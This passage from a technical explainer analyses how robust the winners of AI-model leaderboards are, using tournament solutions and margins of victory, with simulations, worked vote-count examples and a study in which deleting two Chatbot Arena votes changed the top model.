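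Brill and colleagues prove the matching result for losers by adding two different models, p and q. Model p beats x, q and every old model that x beats, but loses to the old models that beat x. Model q beats every old model. Both cover x, so x is a loser. One reversal can free x from both only if it gives x a win over p. After that reversal, x beats p and p still beats q, so neither new model covers x.

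That reversal is enough if x topped a suitable group in the original tournament, because we can insert p directly below x, where it keeps q from beating the whole group. If x topped no such group, the reversal is not enough, because some old model beats all the old members of any group we try, and it also beats p. The margin is therefore −1 exactly when x was in the original Banks set, so computing losers' margins is also NP-hard.

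### How far a search can go

These results describe the worst case as the number of models grows, and they don't rule out exact answers for small fields. Every Banks winner is uncovered, so any set of reversals that removes a model from the uncovered set also removes it from the Banks set. A Banks winner's margin under the uncovered set is therefore an upper bound on its margin under the Banks set, and we can compute that bound quickly by counting routes. The same holds for vote-weighted margins.

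If a Banks winner has a margin of 1 under the uncovered set, its Banks margin is also 1 and we don't need to search. If its uncovered-set margin is 2, we only need to test whether any single reversal removes it from the Banks set. In general, we test all reversal sets smaller than the uncovered-set margin, starting with the smallest, and stop when one removes the model from the Banks set.

Ten models have 45 pairwise results. A winner's margin is at most 5, the ceiling of n/2, so in the worst case we have to exclude every reversal set of up to four results. There are 45 sets of one result, 990 of two, 14,190 of three and 148,995 of four, which makes 164,220 checks. A loser's margin is never below −4, so in the worst case we only have to exclude sets of up to three, which takes 15,225 checks.

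Each check is a question about Banks membership, and the time it takes depends on how many cycle-free groups the tournament has. We only need to look at maximal groups, to which we can't add any model without creating a cycle. In *Feedback Vertex Sets in Tournaments*, Gaspers and Mnich (2009) studied the sets of models left out of these groups, called minimal feedback vertex sets. Removing such a set leaves no cycle, and putting any of its models back creates one. Using a computer, Gaspers and Mnich found that a tournament of seven models has at most 21 maximal cycle-free groups and a tournament of nine has at most 43. They proved that a tournament of ten has at most 86.

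For ten models, even the full search checks at most about 14 million groups, which an ordinary computer can handle. The table shows how quickly the work grows with the number of models.

| Models | Pairwise results | Checks if the uncovered-set margin is 2 | Checks if it is 3 | Checks if it is 5 | Maximal groups, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 1,035 | 164,220 | 86 |
| 20 | 190 | 190 | 18,145 | about 54 million | about 11,300 |
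| 50 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 750,925 | about 94 billion | about 14 billion |

The limits in the last column for 20 and 50 models follow from *Improved Bounds for Minimal Feedback Vertex Sets in Tournaments* (Mnich and Teutrine, 2016), which proves that n models have at most 1.5949ⁿ maximal groups. The earlier limit, by Gaspers and Mnich, was 1.6740ⁿ. Some tournaments have about 1.5448ⁿ maximal groups. Mnich and Teutrine proved that no tournament has more than that if all its models have the same number of wins, but for other tournaments this is still a conjecture. They also describe listing all the groups as a feasible way to compute the Banks set, and Gaspers and Mnich give an algorithm that lists them using little memory.

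The Banks set can be easy to find even when there are many groups. The seven-model tournament with 21 groups is a ring in which each model beats the models one, two and four places ahead of it. Every maximal group has three members, and every model tops three groups. Gaspers and Mnich build larger examples by stacking copies of this ring, so that every model in a higher copy beats every model in a lower one. Two copies have 21 × 21 = 441 groups, and 61 copies, with 427 models, have about 4.5 × 10⁸⁰. The Banks set is always the seven models in the top copy, because lower copies only add more ways to fill the bottom of the ranking.

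The same shortcut works for any leaderboard, because Banks membership depends only on the results inside the top cycle. If nine of 427 models make up the top cycle, at most 43 groups are relevant. Computing a margin requires more care, since a reversal can bring more models into the top cycle.

We can also avoid most of the search by finding a few groups that are hard to spoil all at once. In the seven-model example, z1 tops the groups {z1, z2}, {z1, x, y3} and {z1, x, y2, y3}. Only four single reversals spoil {z1, z2}, and they reverse z1's win over z2, z1's win over y2, z2's win over y1 or z2's win over z3. If z1 loses to z2, {z1, x, y2, y3} still works, and after any of the other three reversals, {z1, x, y3} still works. The Banks margin of z1 is therefore at least 2, and it is exactly 2 because z1's uncovered-set margin is 2.

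Brill and colleagues use an argument of this kind to show that a Banks winner can reach the ceiling. In the previous section's example, X beats a ring of five models that each beat the next two. The ring contains five pairs for which X is the only model that beats both members, and X tops a suitable group with each pair. Each ring model belongs to two of these pairs, so reversing X's win over it can spoil only those two. Reversing a result between two ring models can spoil only the two pairs that contain the new loser. Two reversals therefore spoil at most four of the five pairs, so X has a Banks margin of 3, the ceiling for six models.

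## Simulated tournaments: what the margin distinguishes

Small tournaments built by hand show what can happen to a margin, and researchers generate random tournaments to see how often it happens. The simplest method is to flip a fair coin for every pair of models. In *Choosing from a Large Tournament* (2008), Fey proved that as such a tournament grows, the probability that the Banks set contains every model approaches 1. The same holds for the uncovered set and the top cycle, because they always contain the Banks set. *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments* (2021) credits an earlier proof for the uncovered set to Maurer.

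For the uncovered set, the loser of any pair is covered by the winner if it has no two-step route to the winner. Each of the n − 2 other models provides such a route with probability 1/4, so the probability that none does is (3/4)ⁿ⁻². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of covered pairs is 4.5 for ten models, 1.1 for twenty, 0.14 for thirty and 0.001 for fifty.

Fey's proof for the Banks set is more involved. A model x beats about half of the others, and among these Fey finds many separate cycle-free groups, each with roughly log₂ n members. If every model that beats x loses to at least one member of the same group, x is a Banks winner. The probability that a given group meets this condition stays well above zero however large the tournament gets, and the number of groups keeps growing, so it becomes very unlikely that none of them does.

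Counting wins does narrow the set of winners, because the models almost never all have the same number of wins. But Fey warns against reading much into this. In a large random tournament, the highest number of wins is almost always close to the second highest, so having the most wins is not convincing evidence that a model is much better.

### Less random tournaments

Strong competitors usually beat weak ones, so coin flips describe most contests poorly. Saile and Suksompong (2019), in *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments*, let the probabilities differ from pair to pair and required only that each side win with probability at least p. They proved that the uncovered set almost always includes every model in a large tournament of n models if p is above about 1.41 × √(ln n / n). If the models have an order of strength and every upset has a probability below 0.6 × √(ln n / n), the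 uncovered set almost always excludes at least one model. They left the corresponding question for the Banks set open.

The first result follows from counting routes again, because each third model now provides a route with probability at least p². For 427 models and p = 0.2, the chance that the uncovered set excludes any model is at most 0.6%. In simulations where the weaker model won every pair with probability 0.3, Saile and Suksompong found that the uncovered set almost never excluded any model once there were 100 models.

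The rules are far more selective when the results come from voters who rank all the alternatives. Seedig (2014), in *Majority Relations and Tournament Solutions*, simulated 51 voters and took the majority on each pair. With ten or more alternatives, every rule studied except the top cycle discarded at least 75% of the alternatives on average under all the reasonable settings, even "impartial culture", where each voter picks a ranking uniformly at random.

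Random rankings behave very differently from coin flips because a ranking links the results of different pairs. A voter who ranks x above y also ranks x above z with probability 2/3, because x is more likely to be near the top. With many voters, a model that beats y therefore beats z about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. As a result, a few models collect many of the wins and cover many of the other models.

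Real elections are even more orderly. Seedig found a Condorcet winner in 345 of 354 tournaments from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. In the other nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, although one of them had 242 alternatives. Brandt and Seedig (2016) published this comparison of theory, simulation and data separately, in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*.

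### How many models share the highest margin

Brill and colleagues tested how well margins separate models by generating tournaments in six ways. With each method, they generated 100 tournaments for each of six sizes (5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 models), for 3,600 in total. The last column of the table gives the average number of models that share the highest margin under the uncovered set.

| Method | How it decides each pair | Models sharing the highest margin |
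|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | A fair coin | about 2 |
| Condorcet noise | The stronger model wins with a fixed probability | about 2 |
| Condorcet noise with voters | 51 voters judge each pair in this way, and the majority decides | about 2 |
| Impartial culture | 51 voters each draw a ranking, with all rankings equally likely | about 1.4 |
| Urn | 51 voters draw rankings from an urn, and each ranking drawn goes back with extra copies | about 1.4 |
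| Mallows | 51 voters draw rankings that tend to be close to one true ranking | about 1.4 |

These averages stay roughly constant as the number of models grows. An average of 1.4 means that a single model had the highest margin in at least 60% of the tournaments, since a tie involves at least two models.

The urn method adds little independent evidence because, with ten or more models, it is almost the same as impartial culture. Brill and colleagues put back ten extra copies of each ranking drawn, but ten models can be ranked in 3.6 million ways, so a voter hardly ever draws a copy.

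The figure of 1.4 also overstates the margin's contribution, because tournaments from ranking voters often have a Condorcet winner, and the uncovered set then already contains only one model. The margin contributes much more in coin-flip tournaments. With ten models, only 2% of these have a Condorcet winner, and with thirty, the uncovered set usually contains every model. Choosing the models with the highest margin then cuts the list from thirty to about two.

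The margin separates the top cycle's winners less well. On average, slightly fewer than half of them share the highest margin, and the number that do grows with the size of the tournament. A single model has the highest margin in about 73% of the tournaments, but in the rest the tie is usually large. Brill and colleagues partly explain this by the fact that, in large coin-flip tournaments, a model's margin under the top cycle almost always equals the smaller of its own number of wins and the fewest losses of any rival.

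Suppose that in a tournament of 30 models the leader has 9 losses and the runner-up has 10. By the formula, the leader's margin is 10 and no other model's is above 9. If two models tie for the lead with 9 losses each, every model with at least 9 wins has margin 9, because the way to remove almost any model with the fewest reversals is to turn one of the leaders into a Condorcet winner. Under the uncovered set, the number of reversals needed depends on the number of short routes between two particular models, so large ties in margin are less common.

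Margins distinguish between losers much less well. In most of the simulated tournaments, the lowest margin under the uncovered set was −1 or −2, although the theoretical minimum for 30 models is −5. Margins therefore take fewer values than win counts, especially when the uncovered set is small and most models are losers.

Brill and colleagues did not compute Banks margins, because the calculation is too slow in general. Their experiments therefore do not show how many models would share the highest Banks margin.

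### Margins and win counts

The margin is worth computing only if it adds information to win counts, which are much easier to get. Brill and colleagues show that it can, using a tournament of seven models that each have three wins.

| Model | Beats | Margin | Single reversals that remove it from the uncovered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, d, g | 1 | 2 |
| b | c, e, g | 1 | 2 |
| c | a, f, g | 1 | 2 |
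| d | b, c, e | 1 | 1 |
| e | a, c, f | 1 | 1 |
| f | a, b, d | 1 | 1 |
| g | d, e, f | 2 | 0 |

All seven models are in the uncovered set, and each has 12 routes to the other six. Model g has two routes to each rival. Model d has three routes to c but only one to b, its direct win, so reversing that result removes d from the uncovered set. The margins are the same under the Banks set. If every win had the same vote count, all seven models would have the same Bradley–Terry score.

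A model with more wins can have a lower margin. In the nine-model tournament from the section on the uncovered set, a model W with three wins has margin 2, while a model with four wins has margin 1. The contrast is greater with the three strong models that W beats, which each have six wins but only margin 1. Call them S1, S2 and S3, where S1 beats S2, S2 beats S3, and S3 beats S1. Reversing S1's win over S2, for example, would make S2 cover S1.

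W is therefore the only model with margin 2, although it ranks seventh of nine by wins and loses to five of its eight opponents. Brill and colleagues call it tempting to pick winners by the highest uncovered-set margin, but note that nobody has fully analysed the properties of this rule. In this tournament, it would pick only W. That choice is defensible because W beats all three of the strongest models, but few leaderboard readers would expect it. A high margin means that a model's place among the winners is hard to overturn, not that the model is the best.

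Win counts and routes are still closely related. For any two models x and y, the number of routes from x to y minus the number from y to x equals x's wins minus y's wins. S1 has five routes to W and W has two to S1, and the difference of three equals S1's six wins minus W's three. But a model's margin depends on the rival it has the fewest routes to, which for S1 is a model other than W.

Under the top cycle, a model with at least as many wins as another never has a lower margin. Suppose x has at least as many wins as y, and the smallest set of reversals that removes x cuts it off from some model t. If these reversals also cut y off from t, removing y takes no more reversals than removing x. If y can still reach t, the reversals must also have cut x off from y, since x could otherwise reach t through y. The relation between routes and wins also holds for the number of reversals needed to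 cut chains of any length, so cutting y off from x takes no more reversals than cutting x off from y. The argument fails for the uncovered set because a detour through y can take more than two steps.

Brill and colleagues don't regard the margins' disagreement with win counts as a defect. There would be little reason to compute margins if they always agreed with win counts.

### Why covering limits the disagreement

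The margin never contradicts a comparison of strength based on covering. If x covers y, x's margin is at least as high as y's, a property that Brill and colleagues call cover-consistency. For the uncovered set and the Banks set, this property is informative only about losers, because a covered model always loses under both rules. In the six-model tournament, B covers A, and B's margin is −1 while A's is −2.

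To see why, suppose that x and y are both losers, and take the smallest set of reversals that makes y a winner. We can adapt this set to x by swapping the two models' roles. If the set reverses y's loss to a model that also beats x, we reverse x's loss to that model instead. If it reverses y's loss to a model that x already beats, x needs no reversal. Reversals between other models stay the same. The new set is no larger, and it leaves x in at least as good a position as y would have had.

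We still have to check that a better position can't turn a winner into a loser. Brill and colleagues prove two facts that rule this out:

- A winner stays a winner if one of its losses becomes a win.
- A winner x also stays a winner if it takes over another model's win. This means that some model z used to beat x and lose to y, and now loses to x and beats y.

For the uncovered set, the second fact holds because any route from x that used y's win over z can now go straight from x to z. For the Banks set, z previously beat x, so z was not in the group that x topped. The results inside that group are therefore unchanged, and z can no longer beat the whole group because x now beats z.

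### Comparing fields of different sizes

Dividing each winner's margin by its upper bound of n/2 puts tournaments of different sizes on the same scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't make different kinds of tournament comparable.

The scaled margin is much higher for a typical model in a coin-flip tournament than for the leader of a tournament without upsets. In a coin-flip tournament of 100 models, a typical model has about 25 routes to each rival. The smallest of its 99 route counts is usually around 16, so its margin is about a third of the ceiling of 50. In a tournament of 100 models without upsets, the leader beats everyone but has a margin of 1, or 2% of the ceiling.

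A scaled margin is easier to interpret next to the size of the winner set. In the coin-flip tournament, nearly all 100 models are winners with similar margins, so a margin of a third of the ceiling does not set a model apart. Comparing a model with the other winners in the same tournament avoids this problem.

### Which simulations resemble an AI leaderboard

None of the six methods fits an arena well. Impartial culture, the urn and Mallows generate complete rankings, but visitors to an arena never rank all the models. Condorcet noise with voters is closer, because each voter judges each pair separately. However, it makes the top model as likely to lose to the bottom model as to the runner-up. If each of 51 voters picks the stronger model with probability 55%, the majority picks the weaker one about 24% of the time in every pair.

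In an arena, how often upsets happen depends heavily on the gap in strength. If Bradley–Terry scores describe the true win rates and each pair has 101 votes, a model that trails by 7 points on Arena's scale wins the majority about 42% of the time, while one that trails by 100 points wins it about 0.2% of the time. Saile and Suksompong simulated tournaments in which upsets become rarer as the gap grows, but they did not compute margins for them. Even in the setting with the fewest upsets, a model halfway down the list beat the top model about a quarter of the time.

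The few published tournaments between AI models are also much more orderly than tournaments decided by coin flips. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles among eight models that played strategic games, and *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found none among four. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in most subjects of a knowledge test, but its "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length.

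When a tournament has no cycles, the margin separates only the leader from the other models, even though the win counts are all different. Under both rules and for any number of models, the leader has margin 1 and every other model has margin −1, because a single win over the leader gives any model a route of at most two steps to everyone else. A single upset doesn't make the margin much more informative. If the third-placed model beats the leader, the top three form a cycle and all become winners with margin 1.

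A large leaderboard may well combine both extremes, with a few nearly equal models at the top that all beat every model below them. The winners then all come from the top group, and their margins depend only on the results within it. If those results are close to coin flips, the uniform random simulations with five or ten models are the best guide, and about two models would share the highest margin. But those results also take the fewest votes to reverse, which the unweighted margin does not account for.

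## A leaderboard with a clear leader: counting votes

When one model beats every other model head to head, it is a Condorcet winner, and both rules select it as the only winner. To measure how secure its place is under the uncovered set, we can count losses instead of routes. Let x be the leader and y a challenger. The leader has a direct route to y and, because it beats every other model, one more route through each other model that beats y. The number of routes from x to y is therefore the number of models that beat y, including x itself. So the leader's margin under the uncovered set is the smallest number of losses any challenger has.

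In a field without cycles, the leader always has margin 1 under both the uncovered set and the Banks set, because the runner-up loses only to the leader. Reversing that one result makes the runner-up the sole winner. The margin is the same whether the leader won its comparisons by 51–49 or by 95–5.

The margin is 2 or more only if every challenger loses to at least one other challenger, so that removing the leader would leave no Condorcet winner. The plain count therefore depends on which challengers beat which others, not on the size of the lead.

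For the Banks set, the fewest losses of any challenger is an upper bound on the leader's margin, and equals it when that number is 3 or less. After one or two reversals, at most two models beat the leader, and an uncovered model that loses to at most two others is always in the Banks set. When every challenger has at least four losses, the two margins can differ. The seven-model tournament in which x was uncovered but outside the Banks set gives an example once each y is replaced by two copies with the same results against everyone else, and x beats the three z's as well. Each z then has four losses and each y at least five, so x has margin 4 under the uncovered set. Its Banks margin is only 3, because reversing its wins over the three z's removes it. After those reversals, any cycle-free group that x tops leaves out both copies of some y, and the z with the same number as that y beats the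 whole group.

### Leaders in published data

Clear leaders seem to be common. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all seven collections of pairwise judgments it examines, which cover text, search, vision, images and video. In three of the collections the models have a complete order, so the leader's margin is 1. One of these three compares five text models, and Llama 4 Maverick beats the other four.

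The other four collections contain cycles, but a cycle among low-ranked models doesn't increase the leader's margin. In an early set of Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 beats every other model, and the inconsistent results that Gharat and colleagues list involve three small models. If the runner-up loses only to GPT-4, GPT-4's margin is still 1.

A comparison of eight image generators, labelled A to H, has a cycle directly below the leader. A wins between 60% and 74% of the votes against each rival. B beats D with 52%, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. Since E also loses to C, every challenger has at least two losses, and A has margin 2. The second reversal gives A little extra protection, because a shift of one or two percentage points within the cycle would turn it into an order and return A's margin to 1.

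Sampling error can create cycles of this kind. The full data in *Game Arena* contain no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contain about two on average. If a chance upset makes the fourth-placed model beat the second-placed one, the three models behind the leader form a cycle and the leader's margin rises from 1 to 2. So less data can make a leader look more secure.

### The price of a reversal

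The vote-weighted margin avoids this problem because close results can be reversed by changing only a few votes. Suppose one model beats another by p votes to q. Each change moves one vote from the winner to the loser, which narrows the gap by two. Reversing the result therefore takes (p − q)/2 changed votes, rounded down, plus 1.

To remove the leader x through a challenger y, we break every route from x to y at its cheaper result:

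cost through y = cost of reversing x's win over y + for each other model z that beats y, the cheaper of reversing x's win over z and z's win over y

To compute the vote-weighted margin, we count the votes to reverse for each challenger and take the smallest count. If the winner x loses some comparisons, we leave out the first term when x loses to y and count only the z that x beats. Brill and colleagues prove their result about smallest cuts for weighted comparisons too, so the formula is exact for the uncovered set and an upper bound for the Banks set.

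Consider three models with 1,000 votes on each pair.

| Result | Votes | Changed votes needed | Deleted or added votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x beats y | 550–450 | 51 | 101 |
| x beats z | 510–490 | 11 | 21 |
| y beats z | 505–495 | 6 | 11 |

Removing x through y takes one reversal and 51 changed votes. Removing it through z takes two reversals, because z loses to both of the others, but only 11 + 6 = 17 changed votes. After those changes, z beats each of the others by 501 to 499. The vote-weighted margin is 17 under both rules, which always agree when there are so few models. The smallest set of reversals therefore requires changing three times as many votes as the set that needs the fewest vote changes.

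The challenger that needs the fewest reversed votes to win is z. It is last in the head-to-head order but would be second on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard, because x won 1,060 votes in total, z won 985 and y won 955.

When each model beats all those ranked below it, the vote-weighted margin can't exceed the number of votes needed to reverse the leader's win over the runner-up. Arena's seven-point gap at the top in November 2026 corresponds to a result of about 510–490 in 1,000 decisive votes. If the runner-up lost to no other model, changing 11 of those votes would be enough to remove the leader from the set of winners, even on a leaderboard with millions of votes.

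### Changed, deleted and added votes

Adding a vote for the loser of a pair has the same effect on the gap as deleting one for the winner. Reversing a result therefore takes p − q + 1 additions, deletions or a mix of the two, and removing x in the example takes 32 instead of 17.

The three counts suit different problems. Counting changed votes makes sense when some judgments may be wrong, for instance because a judge misread two answers. Counting deleted votes shows whether a result depends on a few votes that a different filter would have removed. Deleting very few votes can also change the top of a Bradley–Terry leaderboard. Counting added votes applies when an outsider can cast new votes but can't alter old ones.

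Voters can also declare a tie. The gap p − q is the same whether a tie counts as half a win for each model or is dropped, so the choice doesn't affect the pairwise result or the number of votes that must change to reverse it. Changing a vote for the winner into a tie has the same effect as deleting the vote.

Ties are a large share of the votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1.8 million Arena votes cast up to August 2024, 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports a lower share, 20.4%, for Arena data up to September 2024, probably because it leaves out votes for "both are bad".

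A pair can also tie, for example at 500–500, and the tournament then needs a tie-break. If the tie-break favours the leader, reversing the result takes one changed vote, which matches the formula for a gap of zero. If it favours the challenger, reaching a tie is enough to reverse the result. In the three-model example, removing x would take 15 changed votes instead of 17 if the tie-break favoured z.

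### Rules that use the size of each win

The vote-weighted margin uses vote counts only to weight reversals, and the winners still depend only on the arrows. Döring and Peters study three rules that also use vote counts to choose the winners, and define the margin as the number of votes that must change.

The simplest rule is Borda's, which picks the model with the most votes in total. In the example, x leads z by 75 votes. Each vote that moves from x to z in their direct comparison closes the gap by two, so 38 changes put z ahead.

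The weighted uncovered set uses a stricter definition of covering. One model covers another if it beats that model and also wins at least as many votes as that model does against every third model. A Condorcet winner is always in this set because no model beats it, but other models may be in the set too. If y had beaten z by 520–480, y would have done better against z than x did, so x would not cover y.

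To remove x under this rule, a challenger has to beat x and match x's votes against every other model. For y, that takes 51 votes to beat x and another 5 to match x's 510 votes against z, a total of 56. For z, it takes 11 votes to beat x and another 55 to match x's 550 votes against y, a total of 66, so y is now the challenger that needs the fewest votes.

Split Cycle, a rule that Holliday and Pacuit introduced, discards the narrowest win in each cycle of majority results. The winners are the models with no losses left. Suppose 11 votes change so that z beats x by 501–499. This new win is the narrowest in a cycle of the three models, so it is discarded and x still wins. Changing five more votes ties y and z, which breaks the cycle, so x's loss to z now counts and x no longer wins. The total of 16 is one fewer than under the uncovered set because a tie between y and z is enough.

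| Rule | Changed votes needed to remove x | Cheapest challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Split Cycle | 16 | z |
| Uncovered set, vote-weighted | 17 | z |
| Borda | 38 | z |
| Weighted uncovered set | 56 | y |

The rules fall in the same order for the image generators. If each pair had 1,000 votes in the published proportions, removing A from the winners would take changes to about 120 votes under Split Cycle or the uncovered set, 440 under Borda and 750 under the weighted uncovered set. In an example by Döring and Peters with four alternatives and ten comparisons per pair, one winner has a margin of victory of 2 under Split Cycle, 3 under Borda and 7 under the weighted uncovered set.

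The margins of 750 and 120 measure different things, so the larger one is not stronger evidence. The leader stops being a Condorcet winner as soon as one rival beats it, whichever rule we use. The weighted uncovered set keeps it among the winners for longer because a challenger must also do at least as well as the leader against the weakest models in the field. The value of that protection depends on whether large wins over weak models should count in a leader's favour.

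Döring and Peters prove that a winner's margin is quick to compute under all three rules. Split Cycle takes the most work. For each challenger and each possible size of its win over x, the algorithm finds the smallest total change to the results that leaves every chain of wins from x to the challenger with at least one result narrower than that win. This is a standard minimum-cut problem on a network.

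Finding a loser's margin is easy for Borda, but NP-complete for the weighted uncovered set and Split Cycle. The proof for the weighted uncovered set starts from set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. In the tournament that Döring and Peters build, each item is a model that covers the loser, and each set is a weak model. One extra vote for the loser against a weak model stops every item in that set from covering the loser, so finding the fewest votes means finding the smallest cover. The Split Cycle proof uses a similar problem about choosing a few points in a network so that every other point has a chosen neighbour.

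All these definitions assume the same number of votes on every pair. An LLM-judged round robin meets this condition, but an arena doesn't. If x beats z by 60–40 and y loses to z by 300–350, y has more votes against z than x has, although y did worse. The vote-weighted margin for the uncovered set doesn't have this problem, because it never compares vote counts from different pairs.

### Pairs with few votes

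Unequal numbers of votes affect the vote-weighted margin in another way. A 3–0 result takes two changed votes to reverse, while a 5,200–4,800 result takes 201. A low margin may therefore mean that the platform rarely showed a pair, even if one model is much better.

The number of votes per pair also limits the margin. If the leader's comparison with the runner-up has N votes, reversing even a unanimous result takes only ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 changed votes. At Arena's average of about 100 votes per pair, the leader of an ordered field can have a margin of at most 51.

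Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, has less data per pair. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports 137,293 decisive votes on conversations in French among 116 models, an average of about 21 for each of the 6,670 possible pairs. If the votes were spread evenly, a leader that won every vote in an ordered field would have a margin of 11.

Votes are spread unevenly across pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that people had compared only 3,455 (42%) of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 Arena models. Bakshi and colleagues found at least 50 decisive votes for 2,650 pairs, about a third. A smaller Arena release from 2025 covers a larger share of its pairs, with at least 30 decisive votes for 981 of the 1,378 pairs among its 53 models.

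Researchers who need results for most pairs discard many of the models in that release. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) keeps 23 of the 53, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) keeps 16. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) uses nine. It keeps only decisive votes on single-exchange conversations and sets a length limit, which leaves 65,636 of 135,634 votes. Even among the nine models, only 33 of the 36 pairs reach the minimum of 100 votes. Restricting the data to English would have left only three pairs.

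A lower threshold keeps more models but produces arrows that fewer changed votes can reverse. Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison per pair in three of their seven collections. If a result rests on one vote, changing that vote reverses it, so a Condorcet winner in such data may have a vote-weighted margin of 1 even if its other wins are large.

### Pairs with no votes

Bradley–Terry scores can fill the gaps, since they predict a result for every pair as long as chains of comparisons connect all the models. Relying on them is risky when few comparisons link the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that retiring models leaves Arena with sparse or disconnected comparisons. In its simulations, the scores recover the correct ranking from dense data but misplace several models when the data is sparse.

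Predictions are also biased for closely related models. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model are more lopsided than the scores imply, perhaps because people judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Reversing the actual result would require changing about 1,147 votes, compared with 804 for the implied result. Their simulations suggest that about 260 direct votes are enough to estimate such a win rate to within three percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents have an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many votes are used.

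Alternatively, we can leave the gaps open and work with a partial tournament, in which some pairs of models have no result. In 2015, Aziz and colleagues distinguished a partial tournament's possible winners, which win under at least one way of filling the gaps, from its necessary winners, which win under every way.

Weighted margins can identify both if the known results are given weights too high for them to be reversed. Under the uncovered set, the necessary winners are the models with a known route to every rival.

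Suppose that nobody had compared x and z in the three-model example. We would still know that x beats y and y beats z. If x beats z, x is the only winner, and if z beats x, the three models form a cycle and all of them win. So x is a necessary winner, and y and z are possible winners. If the missing pair were x and y instead, either could be the Condorcet winner, so neither would be a necessary winner.

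Known routes also give a margin that holds whatever the results of the missing comparisons. For each rival, we add up the votes needed to break the known routes to it. The lowest total is the guaranteed margin. Without the comparison between x and z, the only known route from x to z goes through y and takes 6 votes to break. The guaranteed margin of x is therefore 6, compared with 17 when its narrow win over z is known.

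A new leader can often be a necessary winner without having met every older model. If it beats a model that earlier beat a retired one, it has a known route to the retired model. But a single route gives little protection against reversed judgments, especially if it depends on a pair with few votes.

### Which results settle the outcome

Under the uncovered set, m − 1 results are enough to guarantee that a winner among m models keeps its place. In *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) study which results are enough to prove that a model loses, whatever the other results are. For the uncovered set, this also takes at most m − 1 results, because proving that some model covers the loser takes one result for each of the loser's rivals.

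When there is a Condorcet winner, its m − 1 wins prove both that it is a winner and that every other model is a loser. If the leader has not been compared with every other model, it may still be certain to be a winner while the rest of the winners are undetermined, as in the example without a comparison between x and z.

Gharat and colleagues assume that a Condorcet winner exists, so a single loss to any opponent rules a model out. In the three-model example, x's win over y and y's win over z are enough to identify x as the winner, without comparing x and z. They prove that, when high confidence is required, the cheapest way to find the winner is to concentrate on one such loss for each of the other models. They choose the opponent that gives the clearest result for the money, since some models cost more to run. Without the assumption, z might beat x, and then there would be no Condorcet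 winner.

We can also measure these collections in votes. With 1,000 votes on a pair, 501 votes for one side settle the result, so 1,002 of the 3,000 votes in the example are enough to prove that x is in the uncovered set. For the weighted uncovered set, proving that a model wins takes at least 1,001 votes, according to the bounds in the earlier paper by Contet and colleagues, and proving that a model loses never takes more than 1,501.

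For that rule, finding the shortest proof that a model wins is NP-complete, while the shortest proof that a model loses can be found quickly. Margins follow the opposite pattern, since it is easy to compute how many judgments must be reversed to remove a winner but hard to compute how many must be reversed to make a loser win. This is because a proof that a model wins has to rule out every way of removing it, whereas its margin depends only on the way that reverses the fewest judgments.

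Short proofs don't show which results need more data. Both of the two-result collections that guarantee x's place include its win over y, but reversing that win would take 51 changed votes. x can lose its place if 17 changed votes reverse the two close results involving z. An evaluator who can collect more judgments would therefore learn more about how secure x's place is by collecting them on those two pairs.

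## Chatbot Arena: two deleted votes that changed the top model

No one seems to have published the margin of victory for arena votes, but Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question about Bradley–Terry scores in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They looked for the fewest votes whose deletion puts a different model in first place. Among 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough.

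The test shows whether a ranking depends on a handful of votes, even if nobody cheated. This matters to a company that picks the top model for its own work. In *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026), the study's senior author, Tamara Broderick, says that if a model's first place depends on two or three votes, users can't assume it will do better than the others in practice.

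### How the search works

Nobody can try every set of votes. According to MIT News, there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. Huang and colleagues therefore use an approximation that Broderick and others had developed for checking statistical studies:

1. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each model, as Arena does.
2. Choose a challenger to the leader, starting with the one whose score is closest.
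3. For every vote in the collection, estimate how much deleting it would narrow the gap between the two scores.
4. Select the votes with the largest estimates and add the estimates up to predict whether the challenger would overtake the leader.
5. Delete the selected votes, fit the scores again and check.

If the challenger is still behind, the search moves on to the next one. The estimates in step 3 give each vote a weight of 1 and measure how fast the gap changes as that weight starts to fall. This requires only one fit of the scores, so a laptop can check a collection of about 50,000 votes in under three minutes.

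A positive result is certain after the second fit, because anyone can delete the listed votes and recompute the ranking. The leader changed as predicted in all nine collections the study tested, seven of AI models and two of sports results.

A negative result is inconclusive, because the sum of separate estimates can be much smaller than the joint effect. Suppose a model has 100 wins and two losses against a single opponent. The fitted gap between their scores is the logarithm of 100/2, about 3.9. The approximation predicts that deleting each loss widens the gap by 0.5. Deleting one loss actually widens it by 0.7, and deleting both widens it without limit, because no finite score fits a model that never loses. Huang and colleagues warn of a related problem called masking, in which several votes matter jointly although none looks important alone.

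The reported numbers are therefore upper bounds, and a better search might find smaller sets of votes. For the uncovered set, counting routes gives the exact minimum number of reversed judgments.

### How few votes it took

| Collection | Judges | Votes | Deletions that changed the top model | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
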